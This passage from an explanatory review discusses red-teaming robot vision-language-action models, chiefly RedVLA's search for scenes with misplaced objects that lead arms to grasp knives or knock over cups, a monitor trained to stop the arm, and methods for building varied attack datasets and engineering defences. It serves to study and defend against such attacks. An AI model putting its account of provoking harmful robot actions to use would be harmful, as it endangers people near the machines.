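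Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are also more vulnerable. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1 per cent of normal tasks, compared with OpenVLA's 76.5 per cent, but it also had a higher rate of harm (90.5 against 64.9 per cent). These averages give each group of scenes the same weight, although one group has 35 scenes and others have three. If every scene counts equally, the rates become about 93 and 87 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 7. Most of the original gap comes from 14 scenes in which the harm depends on the order of events. OpenVLA may have seemed safer in those scenes because it often failed before it could cause the harm.

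The team also set up similar scenes for a real Franka arm and ran ten trials of each of three tasks. The arm grasped a knife or knocked over cups in more than 80 per cent of trials. This is good evidence that such scenes are dangerous outside the simulator. But the paper doesn't compare simulated and real scenes one by one, so it doesn't show how often a scene found in simulation would have the same effect on a real arm.

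Searching for attacks takes much less time in simulation than on a real arm. Each run lasts at most 26 simulated seconds, so ten runs for each of the 135 scenes would take at most about ten hours of simulated time. On a real arm, at five minutes per run, the same search would take about 112 hours, and every successful attack could break something. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt can also leave a robot in a state from which it can't continue, so someone has to reset it.

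Zhang and colleagues used the resulting data to train a monitor that detects danger from pi0's internal activity and stops the arm. On tasks included in its training, the monitor cut the rate of harm from 90.9 to 31.4 per cent and lowered normal task success by about 4 percentage points. On two tasks held out of its training, it cut harm from 98.3 to 46.7 per cent and lowered normal success by 10 points. The monitor therefore still worked on new tasks, though less well. Both sets of tasks involved the same kind of danger, an ordinary object in a bad place.

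The main limitation of RedVLA's search is that it misses harm for which nobody wrote a rule. It also covers only one way of causing harm, so it would not find a weakness to lasers or forged commands. The team acknowledges that its fixed lists of objects and harms limit the variety of what the search can find. RedVLA is still an unusual addition, since ten of the 12 earlier attack methods that the paper compares with it alter prompts or pixels.

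### Rewarding a search for variety

A search that is rewarded only for success can keep returning to the same weakness, as AutoDAN did with text attacks. A search could instead give each new scene $x$ a score such as

$$\text{score}(x) = h(x) + \lambda \min_{z\in A} d(x,z),$$

where $h$ is the harm, $A$ is the set of failures already found, $d$ measures how much two scenes differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much novelty counts.

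The measure $d$ determines what kind of variety the search finds. If $d$ measures the distance between object positions, the search might return 50 scenes that differ only in where the same knife is placed. A measure that compares types of harm would favour a mix of harms, such as fires, spills and collisions. RedVLA runs a separate search for each harm on its list to get variety, which works well if the list is good.

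### Shared test sites and pooled incidents

At a shared test site, many real devices could face the same attack, which simulation can't offer. Jammertest already does this for satellite navigation. A similar site with five robot arms, each running 12 trials an hour for eight hours, could record 480 trials a day. Visiting teams would bring different sensors and pay for much of the equipment.

Contests are better at producing new ideas. But a robot contest would cost more than the prompt-injection contest described earlier, because it would need hardware, supervision and repairs. Contestants also concentrate on whatever wins, so if the prize goes to the first team to stop the robot, few teams will spend a week on an attack that makes it slightly inaccurate. Organisers could pay for each new attack mechanism and require entrants to hand over their logs, including those of failed attempts.

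Pooling incident records is the only one of these methods that shows what attackers choose to do. Companies are unlikely to publish such records, but a trusted host could keep them and run other people's detectors on them. The host would return only the scores, so the records would stay on its computers. Because outsiders could not inspect the records, they would find it harder to discover wrong labels like those in SWaT. The pool would also miss any attack that its members had mistaken for a fault.

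| Method | Main cost | What it covers best | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated simulation | Measurements on each sensor model | Scenes and strengths | Physics that nobody measured |
| Automatic search | Computing time and written rules for harm | Unexpected failures in ordinary scenes | Harms without a rule |
| Shared sites | Staff, safety and equipment | Real devices | Attacks too dangerous to stage |
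| Contests | Prizes, supervision and repairs | New ideas for attacks | Attacks that don't win prizes |
| Pooled incidents | Legal agreements, storage and privacy | Attackers' real choices | Attacks that nobody recognised |

The methods would work best together. A contest could reveal a new attack mechanism, which a team could then measure on several devices at a shared site and simulate in many scenes. The team should keep some of the hardware recordings out of training and use them for the final test.

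### Measuring variety

Suppose there are ten equally common types of attack. A dataset with 10,000 records of a single type covers 10 per cent of the types, while one with 50 records of each type covers all of them with only 500 records.

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of the attacks in the large set. That figure is very precise for one type of attack, but the detector's overall catch rate could be anywhere from 9.5 to 99.5 per cent, because nobody has tested it on the other nine types. With the small set, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points for each type but only about 4 points overall, if the records are independent. The large set would be better only if its one type made up nearly all the attacks the machine was likely to face.

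Counting types isn't enough if a few records of each are lost in a mass of repeats. One common measure is the effective number of types,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of records that belong to type $k$. It is 1 for the large set and 10 for the small one. If someone merged the two sets, the result would have 10,500 records and all ten types, but an effective number of only 1.09. A developer who trained on random samples from it would hardly see nine of the types, though drawing equally from each type would solve this.

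The answer also depends on what counts as a type. The most useful properties for defining one seem to be the attack mechanism, the sensor model, the scene, the strength and the physical outcome. The table applies these properties to three of the sets described so far.

| Property | *Phantom Menace* training data | ATLAS | RedVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Six camera attacks | Added and removed LiDAR points | Misplaced objects |
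| Sensor model | Simulated cameras | One LiDAR setup | Simulated cameras |
| Scene | Four suites of tasks | 195 drives | 135 scenes |
| Strength | Weak to strong | Twelve settings | Object position |
| Physical outcome | Task success | None | Ten groups of harm |

Each set varies only some factors, and none varies the real sensor model, although hardware studies found large differences between devices.

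An attack's mechanism and its outcome need separate labels because one can't be inferred from the other. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* shows that LiDAR spoofing can have several results. Hiding an object can cause a collision, but only if the attack is nearly continuous and the target is close. Disturbing the vehicle's estimate of its own movement can instead send the vehicle off the road. A disruption that looks serious may also do no physical damage. When the RedVLA team blurred, compressed or partly covered the camera images in normal scenes, pi0's task success fell from 94 per cent to between 31 and 80 per cent, but the robot broke a safety rule in less than 4 per cent of runs.

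A dataset's publisher could hold out one category of each property for testing, chosen in advance, such as one mechanism, one sensor model and one group of scenes. Results should include the worst held-out category as well as the average, because a defence that stops nine of ten types of attack has a good average, but an attacker would use the tenth.

### Open release and its risks

Open data lets outsiders correct labels, repeat results and test new defences without rebuilding each attack. The main risk is that publishing exact attack settings also helps attackers.

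Licences are a weak compromise between sharing attack data and preventing its misuse. Zhang and colleagues chose a non-commercial licence for RedVLA partly to reduce the risk of misuse. The licence is unlikely to stop someone planning to harm people with a robot, but it will deter robot manufacturers, who most need the data.

A better test for releasing a record is how much it would help an attacker who has already read the paper. A scene with a knife on a bowl would help very little, so open release seems right. The timing and signal settings that defeat a particular LiDAR unit could save an attacker months, so a team could withhold them until the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

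### Engineering defences

A developer with a limited budget might get more protection from engineering than from attack data. Authentication, which checks that a message comes from its genuine sender, could block the forged commands in the car recordings whatever their content. Limits on speed and force reduce the harm from any wrong movement, including one caused by an attack that nobody has recorded. The energy of a moving arm is

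$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2,$$

so cutting its speed from 1 m per second to 0.25 reduces the energy of a collision by a factor of 16.

Each of these defences has gaps. Authentication can't help when a laser shines into a genuine camera, because the image with the glare still comes from that camera. A robot arm limited to slow, gentle movements can still put a book on a hot stove. Limits also make a robot less useful, and the 2021 robot with the strictest rules could no longer complete any of its scenarios.

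Redundant sensors help only if the same attack doesn't fool them all. If an attack fools one sensor with probability $p$, and fools the second with probability $q$ whenever it has fooled the first, the chance of fooling both is

$$P_{\text{both}} = pq.$$

Suppose an attack has a probability $p = 0.1$ of fooling each of two sensors, and let $q$ be the probability that it fools the second when it has fooled the first. If the sensors are independent, $q$ is also 0.1 and the attack fools both 1 per cent of the time. If they are two cameras of the same model, $q$ might be 0.8, and the attack would fool both 8 per cent of the time. Data sheets don't list $q$, so a developer has to attack both sensors at once to measure it.

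Engineering should come first for forged commands and excessive force, because it doesn't depend on predicting the attack. For false sensor readings, engineering and data are harder to separate. A second sensor of a different kind will probably protect a robot better than another 10,000 images of a familiar attack, but confirming this would take a few hundred varied recordings.
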